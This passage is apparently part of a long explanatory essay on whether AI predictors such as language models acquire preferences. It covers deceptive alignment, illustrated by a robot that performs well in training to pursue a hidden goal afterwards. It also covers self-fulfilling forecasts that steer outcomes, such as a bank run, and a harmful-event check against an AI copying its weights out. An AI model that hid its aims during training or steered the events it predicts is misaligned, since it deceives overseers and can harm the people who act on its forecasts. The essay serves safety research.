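Suppose that $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = 50x$. With 10 situations, a network of ready-made rules ($x = 0$) gets 100 bits per situation, while a network built entirely for search ($x = 20$) gets 20. With 1,000 situations, the rules get only 1 bit per situation, and search still gets 20. Search gets more bits than the rules whenever there are more than 50 situations.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model that rests on questionable simplifications. They also suggest that predicting people might require a process similar to human judgment, with motives of its own, and that a network able to reason about other people's planning could use the same process to plan. Both points apply to pretraining data, which is extremely varied and mostly written by people. The variety that removes shared preferences would then also encourage search inside the network.

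Nordby accepts most of this, and in *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* expects some inner optimization in any sufficiently capable predictor, but disagrees about what it would search for. A routine that searches for the move a club player would probably choose has no preference about who wins. A routine that searches for the output that would bring about some event in the world would be dangerous. Nordby doubts that pretraining produces this second kind, because at each stage of its development it would have to lower the loss more than any simpler alternative that training could find.

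How much computation a network can do on each input also matters. As an extreme case, the FAQ describes a predictor that passes its input into a simulated fantasy world, where a hero quests for years and brings back a scroll with 50,257 runes, one for each token in the vocabulary. A world like that has space for all sorts of goals, and a scheming wizard in it might work out what the scroll is for. Real networks pass each input through a fixed number of layers, and Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on running time to favour ready-made rules over search. A model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back can take far more steps, though ordinary pretraining doesn't adjust the network through that loop.

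### Could a stray aim survive long enough to hide?

Nordby's example of training a simulated two-legged figure to move illustrates the premise about constant correction. In one method, the figure gets 100 points only if it crosses a distant line, so it may flop along like a fish or exploit a bug that launches it sideways at Mach 7. In the other, every movement earns or loses points for things such as how closely it resembles recorded human motion, and the figure learns something much more like walking. Pretraining is closer to the second method, because a document of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 separate corrections, whereas a long task in reinforcement learning may supply a single score.

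Presumably, an unwanted aim would first appear in a network that doesn't yet understand that it is in training. The aim would make the network's predictions worse, so the training algorithm would weaken it. The aim could avoid this only if the network developed the ability to conceal it at the same time.

Concealment of this sort is called deceptive alignment. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a robot on a small grid has the goal of reaching corner B, but its training rewards reaching corner A. It will run five times, and only the first two runs are training. If it goes to B during training, the training algorithm will change its goal to A, so it will reach B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, its goal will stay the same, and it can go to B in the remaining three. A robot that knows all this will perform perfectly in training so that it can reach B afterwards.

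They give three conditions for deceptive alignment:

1. The network has an objective that extends across changes to its weights.
2. It can understand that training selects for something, and has some idea what.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end.

Pretraining does little to produce an objective of the first kind, because nothing it rewards carries over from one document to the next. The third condition is easier to meet, since a model can learn from published descriptions of language models that training stops. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that understanding its own situation, the second condition, gives a network only a small advantage in predicting text, so the network may not develop that understanding for a long time. It would eventually help, for instance in predicting papers about language models or the decisions of AI companies.

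Nordby's most plausible route to failure starts with a general search routine that can be pointed at any target and is so useful that much of the network's prediction comes to depend on it. Once the routine can understand that it is in training, its target changes abruptly from "predict this text" to some other aim, and it keeps predicting as a means to that aim. Nordby doubts that training tends to find such a routine, that the target could change too fast for the training algorithm to correct it, and that a routine with an extra job would predict as well as it did before. These doubts are reasonable, but they are expectations about how training behaves, and the FAQ gives no measurements to support them. The last doubt seems the weakest, because if the hidden aim requires only an occasional check on whether training is over, it might barely worsen the routine's predictions.

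*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives a different reason for optimism, based on simplicity. Training tends to favour networks with a short description. A goal such as "satisfy human preferences" takes many bits to specify, so an honest network with that goal may be more complex than a deceptive one that has a short goal of its own, works out what its trainers want and supplies it. "Predict the next token" is already a short goal for a network that understands the world, so deception would make the network little or no simpler.

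The network also has to specify which stream of data it is predicting, which the paper compares to knowing where a camera points. One possible specification is "whatever appeared on these websites between 2015 and 2022", but the network still needs a rule for cases this doesn't cover. A deceptive network could use "whatever gets me the most power", which may be a shorter rule. The paper still judges deceptive agents relatively unlikely to come out of pretraining, and considers prediction the easiest goal to instil among the safe and useful approaches its authors know of. That ranking only compares prediction with other goals, so it doesn't establish how large the remaining risk is.

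The paper also describes how a harmless ability might turn into an aim. A network that predicts people well must be able to work out long-term plans, because people make them. Training could lead the network to use this ability to choose its own outputs instead of to predict a planner. According to the paper, this is more likely once developers add reinforcement learning.

### Text unlike the training data

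Training corrects the network's predictions only on text in the training data. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. Because "go to the door" and "go to something red" produce the same behavior in these mazes, training could instill either goal. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent may navigate skillfully to the furniture.

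In *Implied utilities of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, Nordby concedes that a capable inner optimizer could in principle persist by predicting familiar text extremely well and doing something else on unfamiliar text. But Nordby expects the output on unfamiliar text to be mostly badly calibrated guesses that serve no goal. Some kinds of unfamiliar text might produce agent-like behaviour, as some ordinary prompts do. The agents produced by different kinds of text would have no reason to share an aim unless a single hidden optimizer already controlled them all, which constant correction is supposed to prevent.

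This is plausible, and Nordby asks for experiments to test it. Pretraining itself offers the least support on this point, because it never corrected the model's predictions there. How much that matters depends on how the model is used. Someone who runs a base model for days on a record of its own actions may be giving it text unlike any on which training corrected its predictions.

### More able than the author

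Training a network on human text doesn't necessarily limit it to the abilities of the people who wrote that text, as Yudkowsky (2023) explains in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. For example, when a text prints a hash followed by its password, predicting the password takes far more ability than writing it did. Similarly, the network has to predict each word of a rap battle in a fixed number of steps, even if the writer spent an hour on the verses.

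A predictor can also reproduce someone's mistakes without being error-prone itself. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows a man so well that she can guess which errors he will make, and who makes them when she plays him. The chess network Maia-2 is a modest real example, because it contained most of what it needed to find the best move while it predicted a novice's blunder.

Yudkowsky's examples show that training keeps rewarding better prediction beyond human ability. They don't show that any existing network has surpassed human ability at prediction, or that such a network would have preferences. Some commenters objected to the post's last line, which says that GPTs are predictors, not imitators or simulators. They pointed out that the argument establishes only that the training task is prediction. Greater ability bears on preferences indirectly, because a network must be fairly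 capable to understand its training and hide an aim during it.

### When the likeliest author is a dangerous AI

Bereska and Gavves (2023), in *Taming Simulators*, point out that agency could arise from a model trained only to predict, either through the characters it simulates or through inner optimization. They then describe inner optimization as giving the character its own goals, which conflates the two. The two need different remedies, because a guarantee that the network has no aims would not make a dangerous character it accurately predicts any safer.

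*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats this as a major problem. In one of its examples, text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series, continued an article about the future of AI and ended it with a statement that an AI had written it. When the author line came at the top instead, the model filled in "Sophia". One explanation is that the model had come to treat the text as AI-written by the end. The paper adds that OpenAI had also fine-tuned this model, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

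The better the text a user asks for, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. An exceptionally strong chess game would have been played by two grandmasters in 1990, but almost certainly by computers by 2022. Suppose that one research document in a thousand comes from a highly capable AI, and that a tenth of those solve some very hard problem, compared with only one in a million human documents. If a prompt specifies that the document contains a solution, the odds are about 100 to 1 that an AI wrote it. An accurate predictor will continue the document as that AI would.

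If the AI being predicted is malicious, its "solution" may be an attempt to manipulate the reader. This can be dangerous even if the predictor isn't superhuman. According to the paper, people shouldn't trust advice from a human who is doing his best to act as a malign superintelligence would. The training data doesn't have to contain such an AI either, because the predictor only needs to be able to infer that one might exist.

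The systems people build around the model can increase the danger. A commenter on *Implied utilities of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* imagined a network that predicts a committee of ten clever people who confer at a thousand times human speed and have internet access. Nordby agreed that a predictor with no hidden aims could still lead to disaster in relatively few steps.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* also argues that relying on prediction is partly circular. Asking a model to predict future research is probably safe if dangerous AIs are unlikely to exist in that future, but not if they are likely to, so asking is safe mainly when there was little to fear anyway. The paper proposes prompts that make it much more likely that the predicted text has a human author, ideally one working in a world without advanced AI. It adds that this will probably become harder as AI systems write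 more of the text that models train on.

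## Could a predictor gain by changing what it predicts?

In pretraining, a network can't gain by influencing the text it predicts, because that text already exists. But when people act on a forecast, it can change the outcome it predicts. If a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make the applicant more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and calls such predictions "performative". A model that makes them could lower its error by learning more about the world, or by making forecasts that push the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

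### When the honest forecast scores worst

Suppose a website announces a probability $p$ that a concert will sell out. People hurry to buy tickets when they expect a full house, so the concert actually sells out with probability

$$f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.$$

If the site announces 20%, the real chance becomes 26%, and if it announces 90%, the real chance becomes 82%. Only an announcement of 50% stays correct after people hear it, because $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Such a forecast is a fixed point of $f$, and an honest forecaster who knew about the effect would announce it.

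Now score the site by squared error, which is $(1-p)^2$ if the concert sells out and $p^2$ if it doesn't. Announcing 0.5 gives an error of 0.25 either way. Announcing 0 gives an error of 1 on the one concert in ten that sells out anyway and no error on the rest, an average of 0.10. Announcing 1 also averages 0.10. For any announcement, the expected error is

$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))\,p^2 = 0.25 - 0.6\,(p-0.5)^2,$$

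so the only honest forecast has the worst expected score of all. Announcing 0 adds 0.01 to the error because the real chance is 0.1, but it also makes the result much less uncertain, which cuts the unavoidable part of the error from 0.25 to 0.09.

Log loss penalises false certainty without limit, which rules out announcing exactly 0% or 100%, but it still rewards exaggeration. Expected loss is lowest when the predictor announces about 4% or 96%. If it announces 4%, the event's real chance is 13% and the expected loss is 0.46, compared with 0.69 for an honest announcement of 50%.

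A learner's final forecast depends on how it learns. Suppose the site starts at 90%, counts how many concerts sell out, and announces that frequency next time. Its forecasts go from 0.9 to 0.82, 0.756 and 0.705, and the distance to 0.5 shrinks by a fifth each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss function is smooth and curved strongly enough, and if a small change to the model has only a limited effect on the data. They call the end point "performatively stable" because retraining there doesn't change the model. A model is "performatively optimal" if no other model would have a lower loss, counting each model's own effect on the data.

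Treutlein and Hudson explain in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that adjusting the forecast a little after each concert leads to the same forecast. Each adjustment depends on how the error would have changed with a different forecast and the same result, so it ignores the effect of the announcement on the result. When the announced forecast is 0.6, concerts sell out 58% of the time, so the adjustments lower the forecast on average.

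A rival site announces 0.6 in one city and 0.7 in another, and keeps whichever forecast had the lower error. The expected errors are 0.244 and 0.226, so over enough concerts it keeps 0.7, then tries 0.8, and ends up at 1. Both sites use the same score in the same world, but their forecasts move in opposite directions. Treutlein and Hudson list training methods that behave like the rival, including policy gradients (a form of reinforcement learning that makes high-scoring outputs more likely) and searches that choose training settings by the total loss over a run.

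*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the aim of performative prediction research as finding algorithms whose models do well on the data that those models themselves induce. That aim may suit a bank that wants to make fewer bad loans, but it should be avoided for a predictor that is meant to have no preferences over outcomes.

### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) imagines a capable forecasting machine that everyone consults. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* summarises the story and collects cases that resemble it. The machine's makers built it only to be accurate, but stocks rise when it says they will, and many people vote according to its forecasts. The narrator comes to fear that the machine will bring about a permanent tyranny because tyranny is "a nice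 reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error", not out of politics or spite. The concert site has the same incentive on a small scale, since a full house or an empty one is easier to forecast than a toss-up.

The story contains another danger that is easily confused with this one. A cluster of connections inside the machine has begun to think strategically. It produces enough good forecasts for the learning algorithm to keep it, and distorts a few for its own purposes. Such an inner optimizer could in principle arise even in a machine trained on a fixed archive, with no influence on its data. The rival concert site, by contrast, reaches an extreme forecast even though nothing inside it thinks.

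Some forecasts make the outcome they predict less likely. In the summer of 2014, one projection put Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody intervened. It helped prompt the international response that kept the number far lower. Suppose people likewise stayed away from the concert when they expected it to be crowded, so that $f(p) = 0.9 - 0.8p$. The honest forecast is still 0.5, with an error of 0.25, but announcing 0 or 1 now gives an error of 0.90. Here even a forecaster that optimized only its score would announce 0.5.

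### Changing the scoring rule

Squared error and log loss are proper scoring rules, but they reliably reward reporting the true probabilities only if the report doesn't affect those probabilities. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) found that no such rule always rewards honesty when the report does affect them. For every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which exactly one forecast is a fixed point, meaning it matches the probabilities that result from making it, but another forecast scores better.

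Such situations are not rare. If the concert's audience paid less attention to the forecast, so that $f(p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$, the honest forecast of 0.5 would have the lowest squared error, but only because the fixed point is exactly in the middle. With $f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p$, the fixed point is 0.3, and the best-scoring forecast is about 0.23, which makes the real chance about 0.29. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if $f$ is drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the real probabilities, except possibly where it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In their simulations with five possible outcomes and a squared-error rule, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities was 0.10, out of a maximum of 1.41.

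If there is a known limit on the forecaster's influence, one can design a scoring rule for questions with two possible answers that brings the best report as close to the truth as one likes. But such a rule penalizes the same small misreport enormously more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained under it might forecast very badly where the penalties are small. With three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to the truth. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so better scoring alone can't solve the problem.

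Requiring honest forecasts wouldn't be enough to stop a predictor from influencing outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, where readers withdraw their money if they expect one. In their formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each match the chance of a run that they produce. Their expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so a forecaster that chose among these honest forecasts to minimize its error would avoid 60% but be indifferent between 10%, where the bank is probably safe, and 90%, where it probably fails. If it were free to exaggerate, it would do best by forecasting a certain run, which raises the real chance to about 95% and cuts the expected error to 0.054. A forecaster that simply retrains on past results doesn't choose between outcomes, but by the same formula it drifts to 10% if it starts below 60% and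 to 90% if it starts above. It can therefore ruin the bank without preferring that outcome, and its forecasts will end up matching the real chance of a run.

A good track record therefore doesn't rule out that a predictor is shaping what it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves a more general result. It constructs predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain "computationally indistinguishable" from the true outcomes (roughly, no test with limited computing power can tell the two apart).

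### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built two small tests to find out which training methods teach a learner to change its own data. They call an incentive hidden if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance but training doesn't teach it, and they wanted the incentive to change the data to stay hidden.

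In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but removes all uncertainty about the first number in the next.

In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns one point more in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to count only the current round's reward, so the agent should learn to defect. If it learns to cooperate, the training method has exposed it to the longer-term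 incentive.

With ordinary training, learners almost never pursued the hidden incentive in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this method, learners often gave up immediate performance to improve their later data, especially in large populations with frequent copying. The performance measure was the same, but the outer loop was comparing learners whose data already reflected their earlier behaviour, much as the rival concert site compared cities.

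Training can teach an agent to influence its own future even without an outer loop that selects for long-term results. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each move from experience, failed the prisoner's dilemma test by itself in three of five runs, with the agent still cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because the agent usually repeats its last move, it cooperates mostly in rounds that follow cooperation, when rewards are higher. The algorithm wrongly credits the higher reward to the current move instead of the previous one.

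Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping. It moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one makes the next round easier, another gets the benefit. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the ordinary level in both tests, although with ten learners and copying after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It didn't work in a more realistic simulation, in which a news recommender changes what its readers like and which readers stay. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner and made readers' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so a model may pass such a test only because it is weak.

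The experiments are good evidence about training methods but weaker evidence about preferences inside a network. In the prisoner's dilemma, the whole agent was a single number that set its probability of defecting. That number can't represent a future reward or a preference for one. The counterfactual standard of Kenton and colleagues helps distinguish a preference from a habit. Suppose the rival concert site freezes its forecast at 1, and then the public changes so that forecasts become self-defeating. A forecaster that preferred low error and knew about the change would switch to 0.5. The frozen forecast stays at 1, and its expected error rises from 0.10 to 0.90. Selection produced a habit that used to keep error low, and the aim, if there was one, belonged to the selection process.

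A large language model can learn far more complex behaviour than a single number can represent. If selection favoured predictions that steer outcomes, the model could learn a fixed habit, or it could learn a general routine that works out what its output will cause and chooses accordingly. Only the routine would count as an outcome preference. We can't tell from the tests by Krueger and colleagues which one a large network would learn.

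### Where language models meet their own output

Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. If they compare the versions by their loss on a fixed set of documents, a version gains no advantage by steering what people write. But if they test each version on live conversations and keep the one that best predicts what its own users type next, a version that led people into routine exchanges would do well.

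Still, picking the best of 16 versions once applies little selection pressure, at most 4 bits, and can favour steering only if one of the versions already steers. Population-based training is more worrying because it repeats the choice many times and starts each generation from the previous winners' weights.

Retraining on web text creates a slower loop. People publish what a model writes, and some of it ends up in the training data of later models. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies why this kind of retraining tends to settle down. The explanation is that the target usually has a part that doesn't depend on the model, which Hardt calls a stable signal. The concert has one, since its formula can also be written as

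$$f(p) = 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8p.$$

The concert's own appeal, which would fill the hall half the time, gets a fifth of the weight, and the forecast gets the rest. Each retraining shrinks the effect of the starting forecast, so the forecasts approach 0.5. Without a stable signal like the concert's appeal, $f(p)$ would equal $p$, every forecast would confirm itself, and retraining would never change the site's forecast. Hardt finds that even a small signal is enough to prevent this, however strong the model's influence, and uses the same idea to explain why language models can remain stable when they train on model-written text.

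This is reassuring about plain retraining, but people don't publish a random sample of what models write. Suppose a model ends half its product reviews with a question and half with a statement, and readers repost those with questions twice as often. A new model trained only on the reposted reviews would use questions two thirds of the time. If the pattern continued, the next model would use them four fifths of the time, and the one after that eight ninths. The readers would cause this shift by choosing what to repost, even though nobody rewarded the model and its loss didn't affect their choices.

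User feedback can speed up the loop between a model's outputs and its training. If a developer fine-tunes a model on all its past conversations, the effect resembles plain retraining. If the developer keeps only the conversations that users rated highly, training favours whatever behaviour led to those ratings, including any influence the model had on the users. This is close to reinforcement learning, even if each update still trains the model to predict the next token using log loss.

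### Does closing the loop make a predictor an agent?

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that a predictor tends to gain by changing the things it predicts. The paper starts from active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which living things try to reduce the difference between what they predict and what they sense, either by changing their predictions or by changing the world. For instance, someone who expects to feel warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat.

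On this view, a language model already acts. Its text appears on websites, people carry out plans it wrote, other programs take its output as input, and it influences how its users think. In 2023 it mostly could not perceive the results, because developers trained a new base model only about once a year and little of what the old model had caused fed back into training. Kulveit and colleagues expected this feedback loop to close through web text, fine-tuning on conversations and, most tightly, continuous training on users' responses. They also said that successive models must be similar enough to "self-identify" with one another. They predicted that models would then learn to change the world to match their predictions, without anyone trying to make them more agent-like.

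They expect self-awareness to grow in the same way. A person who could see only the feeds from dozens of security cameras would have trouble working out which figure was himself, but he could find out quickly by waving a hand. A model that sees the effects of its own output might likewise learn which parts of the world it controls.

One reply is that a loop without selection creates no preference. The first concert site has a closed loop, since its announcements change how many concerts sell out and it learns from the results. Yet it settles at 0.5, the announcement with the highest expected error. Active inference assumes that the same objective governs both prediction and action, whereas an algorithm that fits a model to past results adjusts only the predictions. Such an algorithm would produce a predictor that steers outcomes only if something in the training favoured forecasts because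 of what they cause.

This reply is right about plain retraining, and it shows that a closed loop is not sufficient. It gives less assurance about real systems, because selection can easily enter through reposting, ratings and the choice of versions, and because an algorithm can attribute the effect of an old action to a new one, as happened with Q-learning. Anyone applying the reply to a deployed model therefore needs to know how its developers chose the training data and the final version, as well as which loss function they used.

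### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" that answers questions about the future but is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how well the answer matches it. The oracle's expected reward is therefore highest when it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, and it can't raise that reward by influencing readers.

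But the published forecasts may be wrong. Suppose the concert has a 20% chance of selling out if the site publishes no forecast. If the site publishes the oracle's forecast of 20%, people read it and the chance rises to 26%. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this error by training a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not.

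This is an advantage for warnings because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, someone who asks about future risks wants predictions that people will then prevent from coming true. An oracle that forecast an epidemic as if nobody would hear the warning would give the Ebola projection, and a good response would make it wrong. The paper also describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the world model the oracle plans with, so nobody has to withhold real answers.

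The original design also needs careful use. If users ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, the first may predict a world in which people read the second one's forecast. The oracle can usefully answer a question such as whether a treatment will work only if somebody still tries the treatment when the answer is hidden.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest restricting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. This limits how much it can persuade its users, but its forecasts can still be self-fulfilling. If the concert site can only say "yes" or "no", either answer will be right 90% of the time. They therefore advise against asking such an oracle questions where naming an unlikely outcome could make it likely.

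Other proposals keep the forecasts public. One is to train the predictor on observed results but treat them as given, as the first concert site does. This leads to honest forecasts but leaves the choice between several fixed points to chance. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) deals with forecasts of what would happen under each of several possible decisions, which can influence the decision itself. It makes several predictors compete in a zero-sum game, where one can gain only what another loses. LawZero's approach is to train its predictor so that the consequences of deployed predictions never affect which model training favours.

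All these methods change what a predictor gains from influencing the world, and they work best on a predictor whose only preference is for a high score. A network that already had some other preference could still act on that preference. For example, if the counterfactual oracle's answers are hidden 1% of the time, a misleading answer lowers its reward somewhat in those cases, but people read the answer in the other 99%.

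## Can a training method guarantee a predictor with no stake in outcomes?

LawZero, founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants a training method that is very unlikely to give a predictor any preference over outcomes. It is building a system called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) first proposed the system, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal safety argument for its central component, the Predictor.

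The argument gives good reason to expect that training won't reward the Predictor for steering events, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained network has no stake in them. LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says the system "has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about". The paper's more careful wording, that the Predictor "is given no stake", describes the training. A claim about the finished network needs further assumptions that nobody has proved.

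### Turning claims into evidence

A base model learns to continue whatever people write, including their lies and their pleas for survival. LawZero wants to remove this source of goals by rewriting the data before training, a step it calls contextualization. Measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven theorems remain plain statements of fact. Nearly everything else becomes a record of what someone said, with the source and date. For example, the false claim that the Earth accelerates constantly upward becomes a true record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025.

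The Predictor, written $Q$, takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$, and returns a probability that $y$ is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

which is what one gets by starting from prior probabilities $P_0$ and updating them on the dataset $D_n$ by Bayes' rule. The prior covers theories of how the world works, written as programs, and could for instance favour the shorter ones.

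Suppose a new drug has a 20% prior chance of working. Its maker would announce a success 90% of the time if the drug works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. After an announcement, the probability that the drug works is $0.18/(0.18+0.32) = 36\%$, and the Predictor should give that answer. A base model continuing the maker's press release would instead write that the drug works, because that is what makers write in such press releases.

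Most questions of this kind have no known answer to train on. LawZero's design therefore adds a second model, the Explainer, which proposes unobserved facts that might account for a record. For any claim, the proposed facts must include whether the claim is true, so to explain why a maker says its drug works, the Predictor has to estimate whether it does. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to make better explanations than motives or habits of speech alone, because one fact can explain many reports by people who otherwise disagree. They treat this as an assumption to test. Asked which part might prove hardest, Bengio (2025) answered in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the statements about unobserved facts might drift from their ordinary meaning. The requirements for contextualization have also been listed, but the algorithm is not finished yet.

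### Training without feedback from the world

The dataset stays fixed during a training run. The training objective, the weight updates and the choice of checkpoint must not depend on what the Predictor's answers would cause once people use them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of such dependence with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

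People may later observe the effects of released forecasts and add those observations to the data for a new training run. Such retraining doesn't by itself favour forecasts for what they cause, but the protection then depends on people not choosing the new data or design by how well the old forecasts turned out.

The Predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers, which it does by treating an announcement as something set from outside. Asked how likely the concert is to sell out if the website announces 20%, it should answer 26%. A separate program, the Scaffold, then decides what to announce and looks for a forecast that stays correct after people hear it. In the bank-run example, three forecasts stay correct, and the Scaffold must choose among them by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest risk of harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles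 Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this moves the choice from the Predictor to the Scaffold. The deployed system therefore still chooses between outcomes, but openly. Making sure that the Predictor answers these "what if" questions accurately is an open problem, according to Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues in *The Scientist AI*.

The training objective, $J$, must be positive unless $Q$ matches the posterior on every permitted question. This would close a gap left by ordinary pretraining, where two networks can have the same loss on text written by people but behave differently on text they generate themselves.

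But nobody can compute the exact posterior, and the dataset doesn't contain the answers to most questions about future harm. Training would have to rely on indirect checks, such as whether the Predictor's answers are consistent with the data and with each other. Consistency alone isn't enough, since two people with different priors can both be perfectly consistent and still disagree. Bengio and colleagues state what $J$ must do but don't construct it.

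### Shuffling the future

Fornasiere and colleagues describe a goal-directed agent as one that breaks a symmetry, because it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. The formal paper defines this idea using permitted shuffles. A permitted shuffle is a one-to-one rearrangement $\sigma$ of all possible complete histories of the world that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every set of histories. For example, a shuffle might swap heads and tails in tomorrow's fair coin toss, together with everything that follows from the toss.

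A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every permitted shuffle,

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x).$$

Here $\sigma y$ is the statement that describes the shuffled version of $y$. A predictor that gives tomorrow's fair coin a 60% chance of heads fails, because swapping heads and tails requires it to give tails 60% as well.

The exact posterior always passes. By the definition of conditional probability,

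$$P_n(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = \frac{P_0(\sigma y \wedge \sigma x \wedge D_n)}{P_0(\sigma x \wedge D_n)} = \frac{P_0(y \wedge x \wedge D_n)}{P_0(x \wedge D_n)} = P_n(y \mid x).$$

The middle step uses both conditions on a shuffle. Shuffling doesn't change the dataset, which lies in the past, so each expression on the left is the shuffled version of the one on the right. Shuffling doesn't change prior probabilities either, so the two expressions are equal. A predictor that answers 50% to everything is also invariant, so invariance is no evidence of accuracy.

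A real network will make uneven errors, so Bengio and colleagues require only that the training be invariant to shuffling. The objective must give $Q$ and its shuffled version the same score, and each update must be as likely as its shuffled counterpart.

A training method can treat outcomes equally even if every network it produces steers toward one of them. For example, a method might produce a network that steers left in half its runs and one that steers right in the other half. Swapping left and right would reveal nothing wrong. The rival concert site's method, which keeps the best-scoring forecast, passes the same kind of test when full and empty halls are swapped, because announcing 0 scores exactly as well as announcing 1. Other shuffles may expose such methods, and LawZero's plain-language rule does forbid the site's method. But Bengio and colleagues connect that rule to the formal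 definition only for one standard kind of violation, and leave the exact relationship to future work.

### Steering a random walk

To illustrate the definition, the paper uses a counter that starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor announces the probability of a step to the right, and any probability it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the true one. If it announces 70%, the counter moves right 70% of the time. (The inequality printed in the paper would make the forecasts self-defeating, but the text describes self-fulfilling ones, and the symmetry result is the same either way.) All these forecasts are accurate, so a Predictor required only to be accurate can still steer the counter left or right.

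Let $b(z) = Q(\text{right} \mid z) - \tfrac12$ be the push to the right when the counter is at $z$. A mirror-image shuffle swaps a step right from $z$ with a step left from $-z$. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy

$$Q(\text{right} \mid z) = Q(\text{left} \mid -z) = 1 - Q(\text{right} \mid -z),$$

which gives $b(-z) = -b(z)$. Mathematicians call such a function odd. If the Predictor announces 70% at position 3, it must announce 30% at −3, and it must announce 50% at 0. To bring the counter to 5 from anywhere, it would have to push right at both 3 and −3, so no invariant predictor can do this.

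An invariant predictor can, however, keep the counter near 0. It satisfies the equation if it announces 25% when the counter is to the right of 0, 75% when it is to the left and 50% when it is at 0. In the long run, the counter then spends a third of its time at 0 and 78% within one step of it. Without steering, the counter would be about eight steps from 0, on average, after 100 moves. An invariant predictor could also steer the counter towards 5 from every positive position, provided it steered equally strongly towards −5 from every negative one.

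In a second example, the counter moves around a ring, and a random draw after deployment sets its starting position. Every rotation of the ring is now a permitted shuffle, so an invariant predictor can't drive the counter to any particular position. Invariance therefore rules out more in situations with more symmetries. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it further.

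Useful symmetries may be scarce for the outcomes people worry about. If the data make it 90% likely that an operator will switch off a server tomorrow, no permitted shuffle just swaps "off" with "on", because the two have different probabilities. Some aims are also symmetrical. A predictor that tried to make events easy to forecast, for example, would have no preference between a full concert hall and an empty one.

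### The bound on dangerous predictors

The main theorem takes a different approach and bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The designers first name a harmful event $H$, for example that the system has copied its weights to an outside server. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold asks the Predictor how likely $H$ is if it releases the answer and how likely if it doesn't. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of $H$ by a set amount or more. (The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.)

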